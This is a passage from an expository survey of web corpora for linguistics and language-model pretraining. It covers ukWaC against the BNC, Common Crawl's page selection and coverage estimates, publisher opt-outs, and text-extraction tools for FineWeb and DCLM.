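Of the nouns that are well attested in the BNC, 98.4% are also well attested in ukWaC, a measure called coverage. Enrichment, the share of ukWaC's well-attested nouns that are not well attested in the BNC, is 81.6%.

The two percentages also imply that ukWaC's noun list is about 5.35 times as long as the BNC's. For every 1,000 well-attested nouns in the BNC, 984 are shared. Those 984 make up 18.4% of ukWaC's list, so it contains 984 ÷ 0.184, or about 5,350 nouns, for every 1,000 in the BNC's.

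Some of these are not nouns, or even words. In a blind check of samples from both corpora, 80% of the ukWaC nouns were real words, compared with 98% of the BNC nouns. The next table applies those rates to the whole lists and assumes that the shared nouns have the same proportion of real words as the BNC's.

| For every 1,000 well-attested BNC nouns | Before the noise check | Real words only (estimate) |
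|---|---|---|
| In both corpora | 984 | 964 |
| Only in ukWaC | 4,364 | 3,314 |
| Only in the BNC | 16 | 16 |

The check removes about 1,070 false nouns from ukWaC's list, which is more nouns than the entire BNC list contains. Enrichment still falls only to about 77%, and ukWaC has more than four times as many real, well-attested nouns as the BNC.

However, ukWaC is about 20 times larger than the BNC, and the threshold of 20 occurrences is the same for both. A noun that occurs 20 times in ukWaC would occur only about once in the BNC if it were equally common in both, so it would fall below the threshold there. Much of the enrichment may therefore consist of words that a larger BNC would also have included.

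ukWaC's size also raises the coverage figure. A noun that occurs 20 times in the BNC would occur about 390 times in ukWaC at the same rate, so it could be 19 times rarer on .uk websites and still count as covered. Coverage of 98.4% shows that very few BNC nouns are missing from the web, but thousands of them could still be rarer there than in the BNC. The BNC also supplied three quarters of the seed word pairs, which may have raised coverage slightly.

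### Comparing corpora of equal size

Separating the effect of size from the effect of method requires comparing samples of the same size. In *Are Web Corpora Inferior?*, Benko did this for Czech and Slovak. He took headwords from a medium-sized dictionary of each language, about 73,500 for Czech and 65,500 for Slovak, and counted how many occurred in samples of increasing size from designed and web-crawled corpora. Misspellings and fragments of code did not inflate the count because they match no headwords.

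The Aranea family of web corpora was built with different tools from WaCky. Benko's *Aranea* (2014) describes collecting the text with SpiderLing, a crawler made for linguists. Suchomel and Pomikálek wrote SpiderLing to find many documents with full sentences quickly, without trying to download complete sites (*Efficient Web Crawling for Large Text Corpora*, 2012).

The table gives the share of headwords that occurred at least ten times.

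| Sample size | Czech balanced | Czech web | Slovak balanced | Slovak web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | 59.1% | 54.6% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| 200 million tokens | 66.1% | 61.6% | 66.9% | 59.9% |
| 2 billion tokens | none available | 79.9% | none available | 76.0% |

The balanced corpora cover more of the dictionary than web corpora of the same size, by about five percentage points for Czech and seven for Slovak. In Slovak, 200 million tokens of web text cover about as much as 100 million tokens of balanced text. In Czech, the web corpus needs to be roughly one and a half times as large as the balanced corpus to match its coverage.

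Increasing Czech web text from 100 million to 2 billion tokens raised coverage by 25 points, five times the advantage of balance. The BNC and ukWaC differ in size by the same factor of twenty. If English behaves similarly, size explains all of ukWaC's lead over the BNC in established vocabulary, and its collection method slightly reduces that lead. This reasoning does not extend to newer words, because Benko's test used a Czech dictionary from 1981 and so could not measure their coverage.

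Benko also tested large traditional corpora without balanced contents. At most sizes, the web corpus did better than the unbalanced one in Czech but worse in Slovak. He concluded that web corpora are "different" from traditional ones and should not be called inferior. He recommended at least 2 billion tokens for dictionary work.

### Words that mark each corpus

A list of attested words does not show how much of each kind of text a corpus contains. For that, Ferraresi and colleagues looked for words that are unusually frequent in one corpus compared with the other. They used the log-likelihood ratio, which compares a word's actual counts with the counts one would expect if it were equally common in both. If a word occurs *a* times in the first corpus and *b* times in the second, and the expected counts are *E₁* and *E₂*, then

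*log-likelihood = 2 × [a × ln(a ÷ E₁) + b × ln(b ÷ E₂)]*

where ln is the natural logarithm. A high score means that chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The team ranked nouns, verbs and adjectives separately, then read 250 random examples of each top-ranked word to see what kinds of text it came from.

| | Typical of ukWaC | Typical of the BNC |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | website, email, students, organisations | eyes, door, er, recession |
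| Verbs | use, provided, help, ensure | looked, nodded, know, thought |
| Adjectives | online, sustainable, innovative, fantastic | pale, soviet, last, gastric |

Words about the web, education and public services are characteristic of ukWaC. Universities, government departments and charities publish a great deal online, from prospectuses and research papers to advice for people in need. Much of this text is written to persuade. "Fantastic" and "innovative" come from descriptions of products and tourist attractions, but the team also found promotional language on university and government pages.

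Fiction and speech distinguish the BNC from the web corpora. In the BNC, 94% of the uses of "nodded" are in fiction, and about half of the uses of "know" are in speech. Hesitations such as "er" appear among the nouns because the tagging program mislabelled them.

Political words are also more typical of the BNC than of ukWaC, even though ukWaC contains many government pages. The examples show that "government" often occurs in commentary in the BNC, such as a newspaper editorial about economic policy, while ukWaC's public-sector pages mostly offer guidance or promote a programme. A list of topics would put both kinds of text under politics, but a linguist studying argument would find only the BNC's texts useful.

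Some of the differences reflect the date of each corpus, not its method. "Soviet" was in the news when the BNC's texts appeared, and the web was still new. Other differences show that a designed corpus can be unbalanced too. The adjectives "gastric", "colonic" and "ulcerative" are all typical of the BNC, probably because of a few medical texts about digestion. The BNC's designers had set a share for applied science, but this did not prevent one narrow subject from taking up too much of that share.

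The method picks out the strongest contrasts, so it never shows kinds of text that are equally common in both corpora. The score also doesn't measure how large a difference is. A word that occurs 1,000 times in the BNC and 15,000 times in ukWaC scores about 59. A word with ten times as many occurrences in each corpus scores about 590, although the ratio is the same, so common words rise to the top of the ranking.

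"Eyes" ranks fourth among the nouns most typical of the BNC, but ukWaC contains nearly 15 times as many instances of it. ukWaC is 17 to 20 times larger overall, depending on how one counts tokens, so the word's relative frequency is only about 15% to 30% higher in the BNC. A linguist studying how prominent the word is in a corpus needs the relative frequency, but a lexicographer looking for examples will find many more in ukWaC.

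The contrast is sharper for the noun "hedge" in Pomikálek and colleagues' figures. It occurs 1,525 times in the BNC and 19,526 times in BiWeC, a corpus 49 times larger. "Hedge" is therefore almost four times as common per million words in the BNC, but BiWeC has nearly 13 times as many examples.

### The range of variation

A corpus's size cannot make up for a kind of text that it lacks entirely. To look for such gaps, Zasina and Lukeš (2019), in *Can a web-crawled corpus be as diverse as a traditional one?*, compared the range of linguistic variation in two Czech corpora, the test of representativeness that Biber proposed. They compared Koditex, a designed corpus of 9 million words in 45 classes of about equal size, with two samples of 5,000 excerpts from Benko's Czech web corpus.

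They measured 122 linguistic features in each Koditex excerpt and reduced these to eight dimensions using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding features that vary together. One dimension, for example, runs from spontaneous to prepared language, and another from factual language to language that expresses attitudes. They then placed the web excerpts on the same dimensions. On average, 78% of the total range was common to both corpora, 15% occurred only in Koditex, and 7% only in the web sample. The second sample gave almost the same result.

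The web corpus covered journalism and non-fiction well, but only Koditex contained informal conversation, private letters and some types of fiction. The gap was widest on the scale from spontaneous to prepared language, where web pages did not reach the end occupied by private conversations.

All the excerpts in this comparison were 2,000 to 5,000 words long. When Zasina and Lukeš repeated it with web excerpts of 200 to 500 words, the web appeared to be the more varied corpus, with 17% of the range covered only by the web and 10% only by Koditex. Short texts give more extreme measurements. A feature that makes up 1% of words should occur about 30 times in 3,000 words, give or take five or six, but about three times in 300 words, give or take nearly two. Any comparison of corpora with different text lengths can be distorted in this way, and web pages are usually short, with ukWaC's documents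 averaging about 710 tokens.

### Usefulness for finding collocations

Biemann and colleagues tested how these differences affect how well a program finds collocations, words that habitually go together. For each of several corpora, the program ranked word pairs by how much more often they occurred together than chance would predict. The researchers compared each ranking with pairs that people had identified, using average precision, which would be 100% if all of those pairs came first.

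One test was to pick out idiomatic combinations of a verb and a particle, such as "carry on", from 3,078 candidates that included literal ones such as "bring together". A random ranking would score about 14%. The other test used 36,328 word pairs from a 1986 dictionary of collocations. The table shows each corpus's best result from six scoring formulas.

| Corpus | Tokens | Verb-particle idioms | Dictionary collocations |
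|---|---|---|---|
| BNC | 0.1 billion | 32.1% | 25.2% |
| Openings of Wikipedia articles | 0.2 billion | 31.6% | 24.4% |
| ukWaC | 2.1 billion | 32.7% | 20.4% |
| UKCOW, from the .uk domain | 4.0 billion | 34.7% | 24.2% |
| Google Web 1T | 1,000 billion | 27.8% | 13.5% |

For the idioms, ukWaC needed about 20 times as much text as the BNC to do slightly better. For the dictionary collocations, ukWaC did clearly worse than the BNC, and so did UKCOW, though by a smaller margin. Biemann and colleagues concluded that composition matters much more than size in the collocation task. The dictionary's age puts recent text at a disadvantage, but they estimated this effect at less than one percentage point.

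Results for carefully cleaned web corpora improved steadily with size, and Biemann and colleagues expected a web corpus of 100 billion tokens to beat the traditional corpora at most tasks. But Google's trillion-word collection had the lowest score for dictionary collocations. They blamed its messy contents and lack of grammatical tagging, though their comparison can't separate those two causes.

### Estimating topic and genre afterwards

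Reading examples by hand shows what is distinctive about a corpus but not what percentage of it each kind of text makes up. Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, used programs to estimate the composition of ukWaC, Wikipedia and OpenWebText. The last two had become common for training language models. OpenWebText consists of pages that at least three Reddit users had voted for.

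He first dealt with bursts, the tendency of a word to pile up in a few texts. A text about whelks mentions whelks in nearly every sentence, which inflates the word's frequency in the whole corpus. Sharoff's remedy was to cap the count in each text. For every word, his program estimates the typical rate and the spread of rates among the texts that contain it, using statistics that extreme values hardly affect. It then limits the count in a text to

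*length of text × (typical rate + 2.24 × spread)*

If a word's typical rate is 0.2% and the spread is 0.1%, a 1,000-word text can add at most about 4 to the word's count, even if the word occurs there 30 times. In ukWaC, this limit reduced the count for "library" from 375,084 to 277,385, mainly because programming manuals repeat the word in its technical sense.

The words that lost most also show what WaCky's cleaning had missed. "Search" and "language" pointed to leftover boilerplate, and "insurance" and "hotel" to advertising. "Nigritude" came from a 2004 contest to reach the top of Google's results for the nonsense phrase "nigritude ultramarine". Some of the contestants' pages were still online when WaCky crawled the web. They had enough function words to pass as English but no meaningful text.

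Sharoff estimated topics with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents and describes each document as a mixture of those groups. Adding up the mixtures gives each topic's share of the corpus. ukWaC's largest topic, at 10%, was music, which Ferraresi and colleagues' analysis had not brought out. Two education topics together made up nearly 9%. Sharoff attributes the prominence of educational and government pages partly to convenience, since such sites restrict crawlers less and rely less on scripts that crawlers can't read.

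He estimated genre with a classifier, a program that learns to assign labels from examples people have labelled. The table gives the main results as shares of texts, which do not add up to 100% because the classifier gave some texts two labels and the table omits some categories.

| Genre | ukWaC | OpenWebText | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 19.3% | 42.0% | 0.9% |
| Personal | 11.8% | 14.9% | not reported |
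| Promotion | 11.1% | 2.0% | not reported |
| Instruction | 7.9% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| News | 7.9% | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| Information | 7.8% | 0.9% | 91.3% |
| Academic | 3.9% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Fiction | 1.7% | not reported | not reported |

The way each collection was made affected its mix of genres. Reddit users share opinion columns and political blogs and seldom vote for advertisements, while WaCky's crawler collected shopping pages along with other pages. Sharoff judged a crawled corpus less biased than the other two but more affected by spam.

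Wikipedia also gives a rough idea of the classifier's accuracy. Nearly all its articles exist to inform, but the classifier gave almost 9% of them another label or a double one. Sharoff attributes these to mistakes and to articles that read like reviews or news reports. Errors on that scale hardly matter for a genre with a fifth of the texts, but they could account for all of ukWaC's 1.7% of fiction. Small hand-labelled samples suggest that fiction is rare. Biemann and colleagues cite one with 200 documents from each of two COW corpora, in which fiction made up 0% of the German documents and 1% of the Spanish ones.

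If the 1.7% figure is right and ukWaC's fiction texts are of average length, the corpus contains about 32 million words of fiction. The British National Corpus contains about 16 million, although fiction's share of it is almost ten times as large.

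## Which parts of written language does a web crawl reach?

The web has no sampling frame like the library holdings that the Brown Corpus team sampled from. A crawler discovers a page through a link on a page it has already visited or from an address that someone supplies. Otherwise, the page stays out of the corpus however long the crawl runs.

The open web has no defined size, partly because some sites build pages on request. An online calendar with a "next month" button, for example, can supply new pages forever. Allison (2025), in *CC as % of the web?*, asked on Common Crawl's mailing list what share of the open web the archive covers. Henry Thompson, who has published on using the archive to track the web over time, replied "0%, to quite a few decimal places", because the open web has no bounds. Nagel (2023), a Common Crawl engineer, noted in *Common Crawl* that a single sitemap, the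 list of addresses that a site offers to crawlers, may name up to 2.5 billion pages, which is close to the number Common Crawl saves in a month. A contributor to another thread, *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, asked whether it matters if an unpopular video or an out-of-stock product page is in the crawl. It probably does not matter to someone collecting text, but someone then has to decide which pages do.

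### Breadth-first crawls and random walks

Most crawlers work roughly breadth-first, as ukWaC's did, and so favour pages that many others link to, which can make the resulting corpus lopsided. Schäfer (2016), in *On Bias-free Crawling and Representative Web Corpora*, describes two large crawls of the Swedish .se domain with Heritrix, the crawler that WaCky used. One blog host supplied 75% of the text in the finished corpus of 1.5 billion tokens.

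Limiting the number of pages taken from each site keeps a few sites from dominating a crawl, but it doesn't remove the bias towards heavily linked pages. Schäfer calls a web corpus representative if every page had the same chance of being included, which is a narrower test than Biber's. A breadth-first crawl fails this test. Schäfer compares the result to an opinion poll taken at one party's convention, which would not predict an election however many people the pollsters asked.

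His alternative was a random walk, in which the program follows only one link, chosen at random, from the current page. The walk also tends to land on well-connected pages, but this bias is measurable because the chance of visiting a page depends on its PageRank, a score based on how many links a page receives and how important the linking pages are. The researcher estimates the score by counting return visits during a long walk, then keeps each page with a probability inversely proportional to it. A page visited fifty times as often as another is therefore one-fiftieth as likely to be kept.

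Schäfer tried this on German-language pages. In his first experiment, the program could follow any link. It took 1.09 million steps in nearly 13 days but reached only 1,227 hosts (a host is one named server, such as forum.example.com), and it spent 91,442 consecutive steps on one of them. Sites link mainly to themselves or to small clusters of partners, sometimes to raise their search rankings. In the second experiment, the program followed only links to other hosts and jumped to a random known address one time in ten. It reached 204,053 hosts in 25 days.

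Correcting the bias then removed almost all of the data. If each host visited only once contributed one document, Schäfer could keep about 125,000 documents from a walk of 2.09 million steps, and the 108,523 most prominent hosts would on average contribute none. At ukWaC's average document length, 125,000 documents would come to about 89 million tokens, slightly less than the BNC. That is useful to a linguist but far too small for pretraining. The walker also hid that it was a crawler and ignored site owners' instructions to keep out, which a public archive can hardly do every month.

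Schäfer thought search engines were no better for sampling, because nobody outside Google knows how it selects and sorts its results. His doubt applies to ukWaC's seed URLs, and more strongly to corpora built entirely from search results.

### How Common Crawl picks its pages

Common Crawl has changed its method of choosing pages several times. It used PageRank until 2012, then relied on lists of addresses donated by a search engine, blekko. Since 2017 it has ranked domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a domain from all the others. For a domain *x*,

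*H(x) = the sum, over every other domain y, of 1 ÷ d(y, x)*

where *d(y, x)* is the smallest number of links one must follow to get from *y* to *x*. A domain with no route to *x* adds nothing.

In an invented web of five domains, a blog and a club both link to a newspaper, a shop links to the club, and the newspaper links to a university.

| Domain | Distance from the domains that can reach it | Score |
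|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | blog 1, club 1, shop 2 | 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5 |
| University | newspaper 1, blog 2, club 2, shop 3 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 2.33 |
| Club | shop 1 | 1 |
| Blog | none | 0 |
| Shop | none | 0 |

The university and the club each have one direct link, but the university scores more than twice as much because its link comes from a domain that others can easily reach. The blog and the shop score zero, whatever they publish. Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality to PageRank because link spam distorts it less. The two rankings can differ a lot, as in Nagel's example, where Stanford University's domain ranked 78th by harmonic centrality and 337th by PageRank.

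A domain's rank determines how many pages the crawler can take from it. In 2022 the limit was 35 million addresses for a top domain and 1,000 for one ranked below 64 million or not seen before, with a sliding scale in between. Within these limits, the crawler prioritizes new addresses and those it has not visited for a while.

The link data behind the ranking comes from three monthly crawls and guides the next three, so past coverage affects future coverage. If the crawler fetches few pages from a group of small sites, it finds few of the links between them, and their ranks stay low. Some addresses come instead from sitemaps and from a separate crawl that starts from about 40 million home pages.

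Each monthly Common Crawl release covers only a small share of the addresses in its database. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) drew on mid-2023 interviews with Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer. The database then held 25 billion addresses, and a monthly crawl stopped at about 3 billion, or 12%. The director said that a crawl ten times larger would reach further into low-ranked pages and collect more junk. The limit therefore reflects a judgement about quality as well as machine capacity, and Common Crawl makes that judgement before any developer applies a filter.

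The crawler also limits how often it contacts each host, waiting at least five seconds between requests and longer if the host returns errors. Over a two-week crawl, that allows at most about 242,000 requests to any one host. A single month's archive therefore cannot contain all of a large reference site, and Baack notes that Common Crawl contains some Wikipedia articles but no complete copy. Developers who want all of Wikipedia add it as a curated source.

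The crawler also obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the parts that crawlers should not visit, and it does not log in to sites. It saves very little besides HTML, so it misses most PDFs, as ukWaC did. Until March 2025 it cut off any page after one mebibyte, and the limit is now five. Under the old limit, a 200,000-word novel posted as one page would have lost its ending.

Spam is the only content that Common Crawl tries to keep out. In October 2017 the crawler saved 56 million pages, 1.5% of that month's crawl, from a cluster of spam sites. Staff now look for low-ranking domains with suspiciously many subdomains or outgoing links, and sometimes intervene manually.

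Baack concluded that Common Crawl is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it, although writers on AI often describe it as a copy of the internet. Common Crawl's engineer told him that the archive's share of the web is "very, very small" but thought the crawl "reasonably representative". Neither of the staff members he interviewed could say how large the web is, so they had no way to check. Nagel's talk lists several properties to check separately, including the number of sites, the depth of coverage within each, the regional spread and the amount of duplication, and a crawl can do well on some and badly on others.

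### Estimating coverage from repeated crawls

The overlap between successive crawls offers some evidence of how much they miss, just as biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. They catch 100 fish, mark and release them, and later catch another 100. If 20 of the second catch are marked, the first catch was about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500 fish.

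The method assumes that no fish arrive or leave between the two catches. On the web, a page absent from the second crawl may have disappeared, or it may still exist and the crawler skipped it. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, separated the two by comparing many crawls. They imagine a fixed number of reachable pages. Each crawl takes a random share of them, *c*, which is its coverage. Between crawls a share *α* of the pages survives, and new pages replace the rest. A page from one crawl turns up again *t* periods later if it has survived and the crawler happens to pick it:

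*expected overlap = c × α^t*

Longer gaps reduce the overlap only because more pages have gone offline. Plotting overlap against the gap and extending the line back to a gap of zero removes that effect and gives the coverage.

The German Academic Web is an archive of 15 crawls made between 2013 and 2021. Each crawl started from about 150 university sites and stopped at around 100 million records. A model fitted to these crawls estimates that each one captured 46% of the pages within reach and that 73% of addresses survive each year. Two crawls a year apart should therefore share about 34% of their addresses, and two crawls two years apart about 25%. At that survival rate, half the addresses disappear within 2.2 years. The 46% estimate also implies that about 220 million pages were within reach.

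The weak point is the assumption that each crawl is a random draw. A crawler that starts from the same sites every time tends to return to the same pages, which pushes the coverage estimate up. A crawler that fetched the same tenth of the web every month would show complete overlap, apart from pages that had disappeared, and the formula would put its coverage at 100%.

In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Common Crawl researchers Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) tested whether one uniform pool describes their archive well. They counted domains, not pages, in 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025. They measured both the overlap between pairs of crawls and the total number of different domains found after two crawls, three crawls and so on. If the pool is uniform, the same *c* and *α* determine both measurements, so fitting either one should give the same values.

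No single pair of values for survival and coverage fit both the overlap between crawls and the running total of domains. Fitting the overlap gave a high survival estimate, because overlap depends mostly on domains that come back every month. Fitting the running total, which grows as new domains appear, gave lower estimates of both survival and coverage.

Paris and colleagues then split the pool into a core, which never disappears and which every crawl captures, and a shell of domains that come and go. If *k* is the core's share of the domains in a crawl, the overlap becomes

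*expected overlap = k + (1 − k) × c × α^t*

where *c* and *α* now describe only the shell. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Let the core make up 40% of a crawl, and let the shell have a coverage of 50% and a survival rate of 50% per period. The overlap is 55% after one period and 47.5% after two, and it then levels off at 40%. A uniform model fitted to the first two values would predict an overlap of only 15% after ten periods.

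When the model included a core, both measurements put it at about 40% of domains. The researchers estimated Common Crawl's coverage at about 78%. For the German Academic Web, where they counted individual addresses, they estimated a core of about 6% and coverage of 51%. The two fits still gave different coverage for Common Crawl's shell, so the shell probably also contains different kinds of domain. Common Crawl's *Measuring what the crawler sees*, a November 2026 post, describes the core as the highest-ranked domains.

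In the 78% estimate, a domain counts as covered if the crawl contains even one of its pages. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the month's archive held 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains, an average of 62 pages per domain. The estimate also includes only domains that the crawler's rules allow it to reach. Thompson's "0%" refers to all possible pages, so both figures can be right.

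The core also limits how much new text each month brings. Baack's interviewees estimated that Common Crawl had already captured around half of the addresses in a monthly crawl. In June 2026 the share was 77%, with only 479 million of the 2.10 billion addresses new. However, a page missing from one month's archive may be in another. Common Crawl's *Measuring Crawled Coverage of a Website in Common Crawl* (2026) explains that the crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change.

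### Kinds of text that are thin or missing

Common Crawl's rules affect which registers it collects, even though it doesn't choose pages by register. Speech gets in only if someone has published a transcript. Lectures and interviews sometimes have one, but family conversations almost never do, and this is where both ukWaC and the Czech web corpus fell short of designed corpora. Letters, emails and messages are behind logins, and Facebook and other large social networks block the crawler altogether. The personal writing that remains is addressed to strangers, as in blogs, reviews and open forums.

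Published fiction is scarce in web crawls because publishers sell it. Crawlers mostly find fiction that its authors post for free and books old enough to be out of copyright. Developers who want more published fiction have to add a source such as Project Gutenberg, a free library of mainly older books.

Coverage of paywalled journalism depends partly on how each publisher built its paywall. Common Crawl does not log in to sites, but PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises an investigation by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic* that found millions of articles in the archive from newspapers and magazines including *The Economist*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New Yorker*. Some sites send the whole article to every visitor and use a script in the browser to hide it from people without a subscription, so a crawler that saves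 the page's code without running the script receives the full text. If the publisher's server checks the subscription before sending the article, the crawler does not receive it.

Surveys of the web's registers also face the sampling problem. In *Exploring the composition of the searchable web*, Biber, Egbert and Davies (2015) asked ordinary internet users, not linguists, to sort web documents into registers. They drew the documents at random from the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand pages in a collection of 1.8 million, which had been found by searching Google for common three-word phrases. This gave linguists their first hand-labelled corpus from an unrestricted sample of the searchable English web, and many automatic register classifiers have since been trained on it. But Schäfer objected to calling a corpus gathered in this way representative, when its makers admitted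 that the method could not guarantee it. Although the documents were drawn at random, Google's search results had determined which pages were in the collection. The survey excluded text that no search engine can show, so it describes the public web and can't show how much writing lies outside it.

Many kinds of text can tell a story, including novels, court reports and hotel complaints. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) looked for storytelling in Dolma, an open English pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens that combines filtered crawl data with sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and Project Gutenberg. They rated about 400 short passages by hand on features such as conflict, sensory detail and how far the reader sees events through a character's eyes. They then had a large language model rate 25,000 more, trained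 small classifiers on those ratings, and ran the classifiers on 13 million three-sentence passages.

The features that concern characters mostly scored close to 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, even though the team had deliberately filled three quarters of the sample with passages that another program had marked as likely narrative. Scores in Dolma as a whole are probably lower still, but because of this sampling, the study cannot show what percentage of Dolma is narrative. Details of time and place were much more common, since most web text contains dates and place names.

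The sources differed in kind as well as amount. Reddit and Project Gutenberg scored high on conflict and on characters' points of view, and low on placing events in time. Wikipedia had the opposite pattern. Among ordinary web pages, creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections came closest to presenting a character's point of view. Project Gutenberg, the only book source in the sample, supplied about 2% of the passages.

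These labels are a poor guide to individual texts. Johnson and colleagues measured how much narrative features vary within each source, on a scale where 1 means as much as in the whole sample. Sources averaged 0.96, and Reddit scored 1.09. Sorting by format, such as tutorial or news article, did only slightly better, at 0.89. Taking more text from Reddit would therefore bring in very different kinds of writing, some with no story at all. The measurements are also fairly rough, since one author rated all 400 passages and the classifiers' average agreement with those ratings was 0.68 for characters and setting, where 1 would be perfect.

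### English and other languages

Nagel's counts show how uneven the languages are. They cover all pages in each year's crawls, labelled by a language-identification program.

| Language | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.2% | 46.6% |
| Russian | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| German | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Chinese | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| Japanese | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| French | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Spanish | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| Malayalam | 0.019% | 0.021% |

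Baack says most of the archive is English, which is slightly more than these figures support. Malayalam has more than 30 million speakers, mostly in southern India, but its 0.021% share of a three-billion-page crawl is about 630,000 pages.

Some of the English share reflects how much people publish in each language, and some comes from the crawler. It requests English first, so a site in several languages may send its English version. It runs from a data centre in Virginia, and some sites choose a language by the visitor's location. Distance also matters, because pages that arrive quickly have an advantage. In Nagel's measurements, 100 kibibytes took about 0.65 seconds to arrive from a .us address and 1.8 seconds from a .cn address. Nobody has published an estimate of how much each of these factors adds to the English share. *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026), by Common Crawl's executive director,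 lists better support for under-represented languages among the organisation's current work.

### What site owners keep out

Any site owner can keep text out of a crawl, and this can exclude a particular register. Nagel shows the robots.txt file of the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, in which the newspaper asked most crawlers not to visit its comment threads. A crawler that complied would collect the journalists' articles but not readers' comments on them. It would also miss any links on the blocked pages, so it would be less likely to find the pages they point to.

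News publishers have gone much further in restricting crawling since chatbots became popular. The *New York Times* and other large sites now block Common Crawl from most or all of their pages. In September 2025 Common Crawl began to publish every legal request it had received, in its *Opt-Out Registry* (2025). Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that the list includes the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, Reuters and *Le Monde*, plus more than 900 news sites under one entry from the News/Media Alliance, a US trade association. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that the association wrote to Common Crawl in April 2026 on behalf of 20 publishers that had opted out, including CNN, NBC and *USA Today*.

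In June 2026 another US trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop collecting and sharing members' protected articles and remove those already in the archive. The trade body argued that copyright law does not require owners to opt out. It also alleged that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying with removal instructions, then much later cited technical costs as the reason it had not. The trade body's lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to misrepresentation.

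Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, declined to comment on the letter. He had answered similar accusations the previous November, after *The Atlantic* reported that articles from the *New York Times* and from Danish publishers were still available despite requests to remove them. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) denied misleading anyone and wrote that the crawler identifies itself, obeys robots.txt, and does not log in or use methods designed to get around access restrictions. He said that Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity, so it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public search tools. He added that a search that finds no captures does not prove that the text is gone from the files.

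Anyone who downloads an old archive file can still get the articles, which supports part of the publishers' complaint. The old files also affect corpora that combine archives from many years, such as FineWeb, which uses 96. A newspaper that began blocking the crawler in 2023 may be well represented in such a corpus up to that year and absent afterwards, while sites that never objected continue to the present. The mix of news sources therefore changes with the date of the news.

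## How do automatic filters decide what to keep?

Common Crawl's main archive files hold pages as the servers sent them, with menus, scripts and spam still in place. Developers turn these pages into training text with a chain of programs, each of which cleans a page or drops it. To build FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues extracted the text of 96 archives and applied basic filters, which left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates cut this to 20 trillion, and further rules cut it to 15 trillion. For another dataset, FineWeb-Edu, they kept only 1.3 trillion tokens of educational text.

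To see what each program does, suppose a sailing club publishes a page explaining why tides rise and fall. The page has a menu, a title, three subheadings, eight paragraphs, a table of the week's high tides with eight short rows, a line about the cookie policy, and a footer.

### Extracting text from HTML

The first program has to separate a page's main text from its menu and footer. WaCky kept a single unbroken stretch of each page, but newer extractors assess each part separately, and their rules differ from one another.

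- jusText, by Jan Pomikálek, who also helped to build the BiWeC corpus, cuts a page into blocks and sorts them by length, number of links and frequency of function words. It generally removes tables, so the tide times would disappear.
- trafilatura tries to keep lists, tables and comments as well as paragraphs. It writes tables in Markdown, a plain-text notation for layout, but sometimes loses what was in the cells.
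- resiliparse applies simple rules to HTML tags, which makes it fast. It keeps table rows with spaces between the columns, although it sometimes runs two columns together.

Developers mostly chose between these programs for speed or yield. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) reports that the DCLM team picked resiliparse because it ran eight times faster than trafilatura with equally good results. The Nemotron-CC team picked jusText because it yielded 28.6% more high-quality tokens.

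*DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides both a dataset and a standard test for filters. It released 240 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl and fixed the training recipe, so that only the choice of data varies. Its main score, Core, averages accuracy on 22 tasks and is rescaled so that 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect. Models trained on text extracted with resiliparse and trafilatura scored 24.1 and 24.5. A model trained on Common Crawl's own plain-text files, which retain far more menu text, scored 20.7. Using either extractor clearly helped, but the choice between them seemed unimportant.

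*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in which pages survived, despite similar scores. The study ran the same crawl data through all three extractors and then through the rest of the DCLM pipeline, which scores pages for quality and keeps roughly the top tenth. Only 39% of the pages that survived did so with more than one extractor. The later filters use only the extracted text, so the same page can pass with one extractor and fail with another.

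Combining the three sets of pages therefore gives a developer more text. The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 276 billion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and university knowledge.

| Extractor and share of pages kept | Tokens available | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse, top 11% | 386 billion | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| resiliparse, top 18% | 650 billion | 47.1 | 47.4 |
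| All three: resiliparse top 11%, the others top 15% | 662 billion | 47.6 | 50.8 |

The combination yielded 71% more tokens than resiliparse alone, or up to 58% more after another round of duplicate removal. Loosening the cut-off for resiliparse gave nearly as much text but lowered the MMLU score more. The Core scores are too close to rank, since repeated runs of a smaller model had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points.

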